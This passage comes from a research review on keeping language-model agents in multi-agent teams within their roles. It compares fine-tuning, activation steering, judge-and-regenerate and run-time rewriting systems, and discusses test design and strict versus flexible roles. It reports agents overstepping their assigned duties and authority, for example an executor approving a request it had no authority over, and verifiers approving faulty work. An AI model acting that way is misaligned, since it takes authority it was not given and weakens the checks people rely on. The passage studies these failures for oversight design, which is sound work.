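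*DriCo* (2026), an anonymous project page, doesn't measure role fidelity either. It breaks "coordination drift" down into conflicting sub-goals, duplicated sub-goals and repeated loops of actions. Duplication is the closest of these to overstepping, as when two agents both set out to chop the same onion, but an agent that takes over a job its partner hasn't started duplicates nothing. The coordinator also assigns roles, and none of the three measures tracks whether agents follow them. With Qwen2.5-7B, DriCo succeeded 55% of the time in a layout called Forced Coordination. In the original game, neither player can finish a dish alone in that layout, so the layout itself prevents much of the overstepping.

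Chen, Lin and colleagues (2026) test a much bigger change of task in *Training LLMs for Multi-Agent Collaboration with Verifiable Information Rewards*. They trained Qwen3 models of 4 and 8 billion parameters and Gemma-3-4B on an artificial problem in which each agent sees part of a table of ratings and the team must find the option with the highest total. An agent earns rewards for sharing ratings that lead its teammates to assign a higher probability to the right option, for asking useful questions, and for using what it has been told. After training, all three models scored higher on all seven unfamiliar collaboration tasks, by about four points on average, compared with less than two when they were rewarded only for the team's final outcome.

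This is encouraging for role training, because rewards for particular acts carried over to quite different problems, and did so better than an outcome reward. But it isn't evidence about roles, since the rate of "disobey role specification" was 0.0% both before and after training when Chen and colleagues checked transcripts from three of the tasks against the MAST list of failures. In at least two of those tasks, the agents have different information but no separate duties to neglect.

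### New partners: one tuned agent and one untrained

Zhou and colleagues also tuned only one agent of the pair and left the other as it was. The overstepping rates on SWE-Dev's 500 test tasks, by the strict reading of the marker, were:

| Agents tuned | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 46.4% | 43.4% |
| CEO only | 40.6% | 0.65% |
| CPO only | 18.0% | 15.6% |
| Both | 8.4% | 0.2% |

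With Qwen, tuning the CPO matters far more than tuning the CEO, while with Llama the reverse is true. Part of the difference for Qwen comes from formatting. The relaxed reading narrows the gap from 23 points to 8, with a rate of 32.4% after tuning only the CPO and 40.8% after tuning only the CEO.

These rates are for the pair, so Qwen's 18.0% could come from the CEO, the CPO or both. Neither agent can have overstepped in more tasks than the pair did, so the pair's rate is an upper limit on each agent's. For the tuned Llama CEO, that limit is 0.65%, so by this measure it kept its role with an untrained partner. For the tuned Qwen CEO, the limit is 40.6%, which is too high for us to conclude much about whether it kept its role.

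Each agent's share can't be worked out by subtraction, because that would assume an agent oversteps equally often with any partner, and the Llama results contradict this. The untrained CPO oversteps in at most 0.65% of tasks when the CEO is tuned, and the untrained CEO oversteps in at most 15.6% when the CPO is tuned. If the untrained agents behaved the same way with each other, the pair would overstep in at most 16.25% of tasks, but its actual rate was 43.4%. So at least one untrained Llama agent overstepped much more often with an untrained partner than with a tuned one. The same holds when the tuned partner was trained without the clarity loss, where the predicted maximum for the untrained pair is 17.1%.

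One explanation is that agents overstep partly in response to what their partner does. A CPO may start designing the product because the CEO has asked it to, or because the CEO has already begun. Another is that a tuned agent prints the marker sooner and ends the discussion before its partner has had time to overstep. Which explanation is true matters for a team where the tuned agent can't end the discussion, though it may not matter to a designer who only wants a low rate for this pair.

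The partners in these tests weren't very new, either. A tuned Qwen agent worked with the same untrained model that had produced its training conversations, although the tests included the bad conversations too. For a tuned Llama agent, an untrained Llama partner was less familiar if, as seems likely, Llama was trained on Qwen's transcripts.

Research on ad hoc teamwork, which *ReCollab* (2025) defines as collaboration with previously unseen teammates without prior coordination, offers better tests. *DICE* (2026) compares an agent's score with its usual partners (self-play) and its score with unfamiliar ones (cross-play):

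$$\text{gap}=\frac{\text{self-play score}-\text{cross-play score}}{\text{self-play score}}$$

A team that scores 80 in self-play and 60 in cross-play has a gap of 25% relative to its self-play score. *MetaMind* (2026) describes creating unfamiliar partners without changing the task by training several teams separately, then replacing one member of a trained team with a member from another run. Both works apply these tests to games and measure performance.

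The same swap would work for a planner, a critic and an executor, but the task score could be misleading. A planner and an executor from different runs might do badly even though both keep their roles, because the planner writes steps in a format unfamiliar to the executor. They might also do well because the executor ignores the plan and writes its own. It is more useful to compare how often the same agent oversteps its role with familiar and with unfamiliar partners.

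### Swapping in a stronger agent

In *SAT*, Xie, Xu and colleagues (2026) make a stronger claim about new partners. They say a team can replace any agent with a more capable model without retraining the others, and the mathematical guarantee on the team's performance will still hold. They call this plug-and-play invariance.

SAT, or Sequential Agent Tuning, trains the agents one at a time. While one agent learns, the others stay fixed, and a limit $\delta$ on the KL divergence restricts how far the learner can move from its previous behaviour in any situation. For each update, Xie and colleagues prove a lower bound on the change in the team's expected reward $J$:

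$$J_{\text{new}}-J_{\text{old}}\;\geq\; L-\frac{2\gamma}{(1-\gamma)^2}\,A_{\max}\sqrt{\frac{\delta}{2}}-\varepsilon$$

Here $L$ is the gain estimated from the situations the current team meets, and $\varepsilon$ allows for errors in that estimate. The discount factor $\gamma$, between 0 and 1, sets how much later rewards count, and $A_{\max}$ is the most that any action can be better or worse than the average. The middle term is a penalty, included because an agent's new behaviour changes the situations the team meets.

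A replacement agent inherits the bound only if it trains on the same objective under the same limits and starts within the KL limit of the agent it replaces. A new model would rarely do so by chance, so SAT first blends its action probabilities with the old agent's:

$$\pi_{\text{start}}(a)\;\propto\;\pi_{\text{new}}(a)^{1/(1+\lambda)}\;\pi_{\text{old}}(a)^{\lambda/(1+\lambda)}$$

The larger $\lambda$ is, the closer the blend stays to the old agent. Xie and colleagues report a KL limit of 0.01 for most of their swaps. At that limit, no action's probability can differ from the old agent's by more than about seven percentage points, so the new agent starts out as a close imitation of the old one. The guarantee doesn't cover swaps where a designer simply connects a different model and gives it the old role prompt.

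A better bound doesn't ensure a better team, either. Xie and colleagues also prove that no update within the KL limit can gain more than $A_{\max}\sqrt{2\delta}/(1-\gamma)$. The penalty in the lower bound equals this maximum multiplied by $\gamma/(1-\gamma)$. At a discount factor of 0.9, the penalty is nine times the largest possible gain, so the lower bound is negative whatever the agent learns. The bound can guarantee an improvement only when $\gamma$ is below 0.5, far lower than is normal in reinforcement learning. SAT may still work well in practice without this guarantee.

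In the main test, a team of three Qwen3-4B agents averaged 56.5 across two sets of competition mathematics problems and an active-reasoning benchmark. Swapping in two Qwen3-8B agents raised the average to 66.9, almost the same as training that mixed team from scratch (66.5). Xie and colleagues label the swapped teams "continue SAT", which suggests that training continued after the swap. If so, the result shows that a team can resume training with new agents, but not how well those agents would have performed without further training.

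Not every larger model helped, since replacing one agent with Llama-3.1-8B lowered the average slightly, from 56.5 to 55.9. It is also somewhat unclear which models made up the starting team, because the paper's main results table attributes the scores behind the 56.5 average to three Llama agents with 8 billion parameters each, while the text attributes them to the three Qwen3 agents.

The experiment provides no evidence about role-keeping. Xie and colleagues deliberately avoid predefined roles, so their agents have no limits to overstep, and they report only task performance. The average would probably also have risen if the two stronger agents had taken over the third agent's reasoning.

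### New sizes and new orders

*TodyComm* (2026) tests a change in team size directly. The method learns which agents should pass messages to which, in teams where some agents may be hostile. When fewer than half the agents were hostile, a version trained with four agents and tested with six answered 71.2% of questions correctly on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, compared with 72.1% for a version trained with six. On a set of science questions, the version trained with four did slightly better. This is good evidence that learned communication links can still work when team size changes, but the links don't determine which agent does which job.

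*LatentMem* (2026) comes closest to testing unfamiliar team structures. It trains a component that turns records of past work into memories for each agent. The training data comes from two frameworks, AutoGen and MacNet, and the tests include two others, CAMEL and DyLAN. Role training could use the same split. However, the method is meant to improve memory, and the tests don't measure whether agents keep to their roles.

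We know of no direct test of role fidelity under a new communication order, team size or role. An easy first test would be to move an adapter between ChatDev and MetaGPT. ChatDev's CPO and MetaGPT's Product Manager both help decide what the product should be, and both often overstep their roles when untrained. An adapter trained for one role could be used in the other and compared with the untrained model under the same prompt. Success would be impressive because the partners, the communication order and some of the duties would all change at once, but those simultaneous changes would also make a failure hard to interpret.

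### Why a separate adapter can't supply a new role

When a team with one adapter per role adds a security auditor, the auditor has no adapter. The designer can run it on the untrained base model, with only a prompt to keep it in role, or use another role's adapter.

Giving an agent a policy trained for another role can work worse than leaving it untrained. When Zhao and colleaguesSwapped the trained policies within their path-planning team, it scored 6%, below the 10% it had scored before any training. A reviewer's adapter might transfer better to an auditor because the two jobs are similar, but it could also make the auditor act as a second reviewer.

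A shared policy can at least take a new role prompt, but it may have learned only a fixed behaviour for each familiar title. If every training example has the same three roles, training doesn't require the model to use the duties listed under each title.

Training on varied teams could remove this shortcut. If half of the critics may repair code and half may not, the model can't tell from the word "Critic" whether a repair is allowed, so it must use the rest of the prompt to do well. A designer could generate such roles systematically by granting or withholding each of six permissions. This would give 64 roles, of which 50 could be used for training and 14 for testing. The test roles would be new combinations of familiar duties. A role with a duty that never appeared in training, such as checking software licences, would be a harder test.

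Evidence from games suggests that varied partners help too. *NestRL* (2026) reports on two reinforcement-learning agents, neither of them a language model, that cooperated with partners that adapted to them. One agent's success rate rose from 53% with its original training to 87% after training with adaptive partners, and the other's rose from 35% to 92%. An agent based on a language model did well without such training when its partner could follow its lead, but struggled when it had to work out what the partner could do. A planner paired with an unfamiliar executor has much the same problem.

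Chen and colleagues also varied the teams in training, using two to four agents and five arrangements of who knew what. Their outcome-reward comparison used the same environment, so it doesn't show how much this variety contributed. To measure the effect of variety in roles, researchers could train two models on equal amounts of data, one with three fixed roles and the other with fifty, and compare them on the same held-out roles.

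### A test that changes one thing at a time

A good test holds out one kind of novelty and keeps everything else as it was in training. For a team with a planner, a critic and an executor, that could look like this:

| Novelty | What changes at test time | What stays the same |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks | Requests for data analysis replace requests for software features | The whole team |
| Partners | An executor from another training run or model family joins | Tasks, prompts, order and size |
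| Order | The critic comments on the plan before the executor starts | Tasks, models, duties and size |
| Size | A second executor joins with the same role prompt | Tasks, models and kinds of role |
| Roles | A security auditor replaces the critic | Tasks, other agents, order and size |

The auditor replaces the critic because adding it as a fourth agent would also change the team's size. Some overlap between changes is unavoidable, because a critic that comments on the plan can't yet see any test results. Changing the order in which agents act therefore also changes what information the critic has.

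The untrained model also needs to be tested in every condition, since some conditions may be harder for any agent. In Zhou and colleagues' tests, both the tuned and untrained Qwen agents overstepped their roles nearly twice as often on SRDD as on SWE-Dev.

Changing a role's title and duties separately would show which of the two the model has learned to follow. In one test, the critic is renamed "Agent B" but keeps its duties, so a model that reads the duties should behave as before. In another, the title stays and the duties change. For example, if the critic is now allowed to repair code, the model should start making repairs when they are needed. A trained critic that still refuses has learned a fixed habit, but it would score perfectly on an ordinary measure of overstepping.

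The judge should record lapses separately for each agent and turn. Otherwise a new partner's lapses would count against the trained agent, as they could in the mixed pairs. Researchers can control the partner completely by writing the earlier part of the conversation themselves. They could give the trained and untrained critics the same history, in which the executor has just declared its own work finished and approved, and check whether each critic still reviews the work. People also need to label a sample of transcripts from each condition, because a judge that agrees with them about ChatDev's reviewer may be less reliable for a security auditor.

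### How many tasks the test needs

Suppose a trained team oversteps in 8% of familiar tasks, and the designer wants to know if the rate doubles to 16% in an unfamiliar condition. Each arm of the test is one version of the model in one condition. For a two-sided test at the 5% level with 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of detecting a difference of that size, the standard approximation gives the number of tasks per arm:

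$$n=\frac{(1.96+0.84)^2\,\big[0.08(0.92)+0.16(0.84)\big]}{(0.16-0.08)^2}\approx 255$$

A more cautious version of the formula gives about 280. SWE-Dev has 500 test tasks and SRDD has 1,200, so both have enough for either estimate. Running both arms on the same tasks and comparing the results task by task could reduce the number needed somewhat.

Testing the five kinds of novelty separately raises the chance of a false alarm. With five independent comparisons at the 5% level, the chance of at least one false alarm is 23% when nothing has changed. Using a 1% level for each comparison would bring this back to about 5%, but would require about 380 tasks per arm.

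The 255 tasks are also too few to compare the trained model's change with the untrained model's. If the untrained rate stays at 46% while the trained rate rises from 8% to 16%, the benefit of training shrinks from 38 points to 30. Detecting this eight-point drop takes about 860 tasks per arm, because all four rates are uncertain and estimates of rates near 50% vary the most. A smaller test would still show whether the trained team had become worse, but might not show whether the new condition was harder for both teams.

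The full set of conditions is manageable for a small model. There are seven conditions: one familiar, five new and one with renamed roles. Testing each with a trained team and an untrained control gives 14 arms, or 3,570 runs at 255 tasks per arm. Yang and colleagues' ChatDev team took 341 seconds per task before training and 228 seconds with adapters. At those speeds, running the tasks one after another would take about 12 days, though several machines could share the work.

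Testing on more tasks can't make up for having only one trained model. If a single training run produces a critic that reads its duties carefully, testing it on 10,000 tasks will measure that critic's behavior precisely without showing whether the method usually produces such a critic. At least three training runs with different random seeds would give some idea of that, and the researchers should report the rate for each run as well as the average.

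## Choosing between training, run-time correction and looser roles

Besides training agents not to overstep their roles, a designer can put examples in the prompts, correct agents while they work, or stop enforcing some of the role boundaries. Yang and colleagues ran the most direct comparison of training with prompt examples and run-time correction.

### Four remedies on the same tasks

They prepared each remedy on SWE-Dev and tested it on SRDD's 1,200 requests. They applied the remedies only to the roles that often overstep: the CEO, CPO and Code Reviewer in ChatDev, and the Product Manager and Project Manager in MetaGPT.

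The simplest remedy is to add a reminder to the prompt, with one example of staying in role and one of overstepping. In judge-and-regenerate, GPT-4o reads each response, and if an agent has overstepped, it sees a summary of its mistake and writes a new response. Fine-tuning trains a separate adapter for each role on good transcripts. Activation steering changes the model's internal state as it writes.

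| Team | Remedy | Tasks with overstepping | Quality | Seconds per task | Tokens per task |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatDev, Qwen2.5-7B | None | 42.7% | 0.755 | 341 | 37,700 |
| | Prompt examples | 25.9% | 0.813 | 294 | 31,900 |
| | Judge-and-regenerate | 15.3% | 0.811 | 461 | 51,300 |
| | Fine-tuning | 11.5% | 0.830 | 228 | 26,100 |
| | Steering | 7.8% | 0.838 | 211 | 24,300 |
| MetaGPT, Llama-3.1-8B | None | 25.3% | 0.685 | 499 | 47,800 |
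| | Prompt examples | 18.8% | 0.724 | 453 | 42,400 |
| | Judge-and-regenerate | 15.3% | 0.745 | 531 | 54,200 |
| | Fine-tuning | 19.3% | 0.722 | 361 | 37,900 |
| | Steering | 7.8% | 0.761 | 319 | 29,300 |

Steering did best on every measure in both teams. Fine-tuning came second in ChatDev, but in MetaGPT it did no better than putting two examples in the prompt, except that the team finished sooner and used fewer tokens.

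Yang and colleagues also ran ChatDev with Llama and MetaGPT with Qwen, but report only quality, time and tokens for those teams. Steering again produced the highest quality. Fine-tuning produced higher quality than judge-and-regenerate in both Qwen teams and lower quality in both Llama teams. An overstepping rate for ChatDev with Llama would have been useful, because fine-tuning had almost eliminated overstepping in that team in the original study.

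### How steering works

As a language model writes, each layer passes on a long list of numbers, called activations, for every token. For each role, Yang and colleagues run the model on the same contexts with and without the role prompt, and average the difference in the activations at one layer. This average, $\mathbf{v}$, represents the prompt's typical effect. They also train a small classifier that estimates from the current activations, $\mathbf{h}$, the probability $p$ that the agent is overstepping. At every token, the software then changes the activations to

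$$\tilde{\mathbf{h}} = \mathbf{h} + \alpha\,p\,\mathbf{v}$$

where $\alpha$ is a base strength, set to 1.2 for Qwen. If the classifier puts the risk at 10%, the software adds 0.12 of the vector, and at 90% it adds 1.08. With the reviewer that rewrote the culture-facts program, the estimated risk began to rise before any code appeared, so steering could act in time.

Steering strengthens an effect that the role prompt already has. Like Role Anchor, it therefore needs a prompt that pushes the model in the right direction.

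The classifier mainly preserves text quality. When Yang and colleagues applied the vector at a fixed strength throughout, overstepping in ChatDev fell further, to 5.9%, but quality dropped from 0.838 to 0.821 and the agents occasionally wrote nonsense.

### Was the comparison fair to fine-tuning?

The researchers who developed the steering method also ran the fine-tuning baseline, so its details matter. They say it follows Zhou and colleagues, but they describe only training the model to imitate good transcripts. They mention neither the clarity loss used in that study nor a weight for it, so they appear to have left it out. This probably made little difference, since the clarity loss did little to reduce overstepping in the original study.

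Other differences between the adapters could matter more. The new ones changed two attention matrices in each layer instead of the original four, which halved the number of trainable weights. They also probably learned from far fewer transcripts.

Steering used richer data than fine-tuning. For ChatDev's CEO, Yang and colleagues based steering on every transcript with overstepping from 2,000 tasks, of which there must be at least 714, and an equal number without, but they fine-tuned only on good transcripts. They also tuned steering's layer and strength on validation data, but for fine-tuning they mention only choosing among saved checkpoints. Preference training on the same good and bad transcripts would have been a closer match to steering, and in Yu's experiment with tool-using agents it worked much better than imitation alone.

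The evaluation favours judge-and-regenerate because GPT-4o is both the run-time judge and the final evaluator, with nearly the same instructions. A response that passes the first check should usually pass the second, so most of the 257 lapses that remained in ChatDev probably came from rewrites that overstepped again. The untreated team had 987 lapses, so about a quarter of the rewrites may have failed. If a second rewrite worked as often as the first, about 67 lapses would remain, fewer than the 132 under steering. The remaining cases may well be harder to fix, but a second attempt would be easy to test.

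So steering is a promising method with one favourable study behind it, and the study doesn't establish that steering beats well-tuned training.

### Preparation and running costs

For Qwen2.5-7B, fine-tuning one role took 374 PFLOPs, about nine times the 42.9 PFLOPs that steering took. One PFLOP here is $10^{15}$ arithmetic operations. Both amounts are small: a processor that sustains 100 trillion operations per second would finish the fine-tuning in about an hour and the steering preparation in seven minutes. Memory may matter more in practice, because fine-tuning needed 45.3 GB, which calls for a data-centre or workstation card, while steering needed 16.4 GB.

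These figures probably don't include collecting the transcripts that both methods need. Running 2,000 tasks one after another would take about 190 hours at the untreated ChatDev team's speed on SRDD.

Once the team is running, fine-tuning and steering save time because agents write less unnecessary text. Judge-and-regenerate adds time and tokens. In ChatDev, it added about 13,600 tokens per task and prevented 730 lapses over 1,200 tasks, or roughly 22,000 tokens and 200 seconds per lapse prevented. That overhead is reasonable if a lapse would damage a customer's records, but excessive if it would only leave a spare copy of the code in the chat.

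### Correcting messages from closed models

Fine-tuning and steering both need access to the model's weights. A designer who can use the model only through a commercial interface can still inspect each message before the other agents read it.

*Detecting and Repairing Role Drift in Multi-Agent Collaboration with Lightweight Protocols* (2026), the source of the judge-and-regenerate baseline, describes a more elaborate system called RoleFix. Each agent must state in every message its role, what it will deliver and what it needs from others. Simple rules check the message first, and a language model judges only the unclear cases, about 23% of turns. After repeated lapses, the system gives the subtask to a more suitable agent.

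In four-agent GPT-4 teams, RoleFix reduced the number of faulty turns from 18.7 to 6.1 per task and raised task success from 52.3% to 76.1%. Faulty turns include contradictory decisions and fruitless debates, so the count doesn't measure overstepping alone. The required declarations by themselves removed about a third of the faulty turns, which makes them a good low-effort first step.

Maliha and colleagues go further with Agent Trajectory Control (ATC), which scores every draft message for role-drift energy, rewrites it and scores it again. To guide the rewrite, ATC represents the draft as a vector $z$ and looks for a nearby vector $z'$ within the agent's own role that doesn't overlap too much with other roles:

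$$\hat z = \arg\min_{z'}\;\lVert z'-z\rVert^2+\lambda\lVert Qz'\rVert^2$$

Here $Q$ picks out the part of a vector that lies in other agents' roles, and $\lambda$ sets how strongly to suppress it. Suppose a verifier's draft scores 0.8 on "checking", which belongs to the verifier alone, and 0.6 on "reasoning", which every role shares. The target keeps the checking score at 0.8 but reduces the reasoning score to $0.6/(1+\lambda)$, which is 0.4 when $\lambda$ is 0.5 and 0.2 when $\lambda$ is 2.

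A closed model can't take a vector as input, so something has to translate this target into instructions. Maliha and colleagues call the step "role-constrained revision" but don't explain how the translation works, so anyone rebuilding the system would have to work it out.

In the hardest test, a mixed team of twelve agents did EntCollabBench's simulated office work. Task success was 59.2% with role prompts alone, 66.8% with a fixed workflow and 76.4% with ATC. An automatic judge rated 67.4%, 78.2% and 93.5% of turns as in role, respectively.

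ATC kept nearly half of its advantage over the fixed workflow when it rewrote only the worst 24.7% of turns, those with the highest energy.

ATC reportedly adds little time, taking 32.4 seconds per episode compared with 24.3 for prompts alone, but the figures are hard to reconcile with how it is said to work. It supposedly rewrites every message, which one would expect to double the number of model calls, yet the number rises only from 12.4 to 15.2 per episode.

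Maliha and colleagues compared ATC with prompts, memory systems, a fixed workflow and two older forms of activation steering, but not with fine-tuning or reinforcement learning, so nobody yet knows whether it works better than training. In their twelve-agent test, the older steering methods did slightly worse than the fixed workflow, which is another reason not to rely too heavily on steering's better results in ChatDev and MetaGPT.

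### The case for flexible roles

All these remedies make sense only if the boundary between roles is worth keeping. Suppose a reviewer notices that a program will delete the user's files. Under a strict contract, the reviewer reports the fault and waits for the executor to fix it, although it could have fixed the line in the same message. Waiting adds another round, and the executor may misunderstand the report.

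Information gets lost between roles. In TeamBench, the planners' messages contained 79% of the critical terms in the requirements, but only 24% of those terms appeared in the executors' commands and results. Kim and colleagues treat the 24% as a lower bound, since an executor can meet a requirement without repeating its wording.

Enforcing roles strictly can also reduce accuracy. Role Anchor's decomposer pipeline scored about 25 points lower than the one that could leak answers. In ATC, raising the correction strength $\lambda$ from 0.5 to 2 lowered task success from 76.4% to 73.6%. It also raised the rate of harmful rewrites from 5.6% to 18.4% in an audit of 100 turns where the agents' responsibilities legitimately overlapped.

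*Drop the Hierarchy and Roles* (Dochkina, 2026) makes the strongest claim for flexibility, that capable agents do better when they choose their own roles. In teams of 16, each agent read the finished work of those before it and decided what to contribute. These teams scored 12% to 14% higher than teams whose coordinator assigned roles, and this held for three models.

However, the coordinated agents worked in parallel and couldn't read one another's work, so the advantage may come from better information rather than from free roles. When Dochkina compared free and fixed roles more directly in teams of eight, free roles raised Claude Sonnet 4.6's score by 3.5% and lowered GLM-5's by 9.6%. All the tasks were synthetic, and language models judged the results. The experiments give much stronger support for letting agents see each other's finished work than for abolishing roles.

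Flexible roles also create extra work. *Beyond Individual Intelligence* (2026), a survey of multi-agent systems, points out that each agent then has to keep assessing the state of the task and what the others are doing.

Sometimes a single agent is a better choice than a team. Across all TeamBench tasks, the full team's average score differed from the single agent's by only half a point. The team scored 15.7 points higher on the 20% of tasks where the single agent did worst, but 7 to 10 points lower on the 60% where the single agent did best. Some of this pattern is regression to the mean, because sorting tasks by the single agent's score puts its lucky runs at the top and its unlucky runs at the bottom.

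### The case for strict roles

Strict roles protect independent checks and auditable records, which are among the main reasons for having a team. They also let a designer give each agent only the permissions it needs.

But a strict boundary doesn't make the verifier accurate. In TeamBench, verifiers approved 49.4% of the 1,083 submissions that failed the automatic grader and rejected fewer than 19% of those that passed. If 60 of 100 submissions were faulty, a verifier with these error rates would approve about 30 faulty ones and between 32 and 40 good ones, so over 40% of the approved work would still be faulty. That is an improvement on 60%, but not enough to rely heavily on the verifier's approval.

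The value of such a verifier depends on the model. Kim and colleagues found that removing the verifier raised the average partial score by 5.5 points when Gemini-3 Flash filled every role. But *Global Coherence* (2026) reanalyses TeamBench runs from six models on 28 tasks and finds that pass rates were 11 to 12 points lower without the verifier. The two analyses use different scores and tasks. Gemini-3 Flash was the most lenient of the three verifiers Kim and colleagues compared, approving 77% of failing work, while GPT-5.4 Mini approved 36%.

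Adding a person to the team doesn't guarantee a careful check either. When Kim and colleagues paired people with two agents, the median session lasted three minutes, and 16 of 17 ended in approval.

### Sharing duties but not authority

Separating duties from authority in the contract resolves much of the disagreement about how strict roles should be. A duty is work that needs doing, such as finding a bug or drafting a repair. Authority is the right to put a decision into effect, such as by approving a release, sending a payment or changing the team's official records.

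Several agents can usually share a duty safely. Any agent should be able to report an error, whatever its role, and a capable reviewer can reasonably draft a fix. The authority to approve work needs a firmer limit, and in most cases it is enough to bar agents from approving changes they wrote. If the reviewer repairs the file-deleting program, it can't approve that version, and another agent or a person has to check it. Software can enforce this by comparing the author's and approver's names in a log, so no language model has to judge anyone's behaviour.

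Maliha and colleagues illustrate the distinction with an executor that announces it will update the shared memory to mark a request as approved. The request may well deserve approval, but that isn't the executor's decision. They also tested passing a correct intermediate result through an agent with no authority to act on it. The success rate fell from 59.2% to 39.8% with role prompts alone, and from 76.4% to 68.4% with ATC.

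Training is a poor way to keep agents within their authority. Even with steering, agents overstepped in 7.8% of tasks. The designer should withhold permission for payments and deletions from every agent that doesn't need it. Training can then reduce the number of blocked attempts, which still waste time.

### Combining methods

The remedies work at different points, so a team can use several. None of these studies tests training together with run-time correction, but their separate results allow a rough estimate. Fine-tuning left 196 lapses in ChatDev. If a judge caught them all and three quarters of the rewrites succeeded, about 50 would remain. The judge would still have to read every message, though few would need rewriting.

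The steering classifier runs on activations that the model computes anyway, so it could screen messages and send only the suspicious ones to the judge. A team that combines steering with fine-tuning should recompute the steering vector and retrain the classifier after fine-tuning, which changes the activations. Any team that uses a judge at run time should evaluate the result with a different judge.

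Before choosing, the designer should measure which roles overstep. In ChatDev, treating all six roles instead of the worst three would have doubled the preparation needed for almost no benefit. The table below gives starting points. If a single violation would be severe, the last row also applies, alongside any other that fits.

| Access to weights | Roles that often overstep | How often roles change | Cost of one violation | Start with | Basis |
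|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Either | Any number | Any | Negligible | Looser roles, or a single agent if it does as well alone | Mostly judgement; TeamBench shows little average gain from teams |
| Closed | Any number | Any | Low | Prompt examples and a declared role in each message | Evidence for each separately, but the examples were tested only on small open models |
| Closed | Any number | Rarely or sometimes | Moderate | Checking and rewriting messages before release | Evidence from the developers' own tests of RoleFix and ATC |
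| Open | A few | Rarely | Moderate | Steering, or fine-tuning if the team can't modify the software that runs the model | Evidence from one comparison on models of 7 and 8 billion parameters |
| Open | Many | Rarely | Moderate | Steering, with a judge for the worst roles | Judgement, based on preparation cost per role |
| Open | Any number | Often | Low or moderate | Prompt examples, then judge-and-regenerate, since both need only new text when a role changes | Judgement |
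| Open, with reinforcement learning planned | A few | Rarely | Moderate | Role Anchor or a penalty for the forbidden act, with regular probes | Evidence for Role Anchor from two small pipelines; judgement for the penalty |
| Either | Any number | Any | Severe | Permissions and a separate approver | Judgement; permissions block the act by design, but TeamBench's verifiers approved much faulty work |
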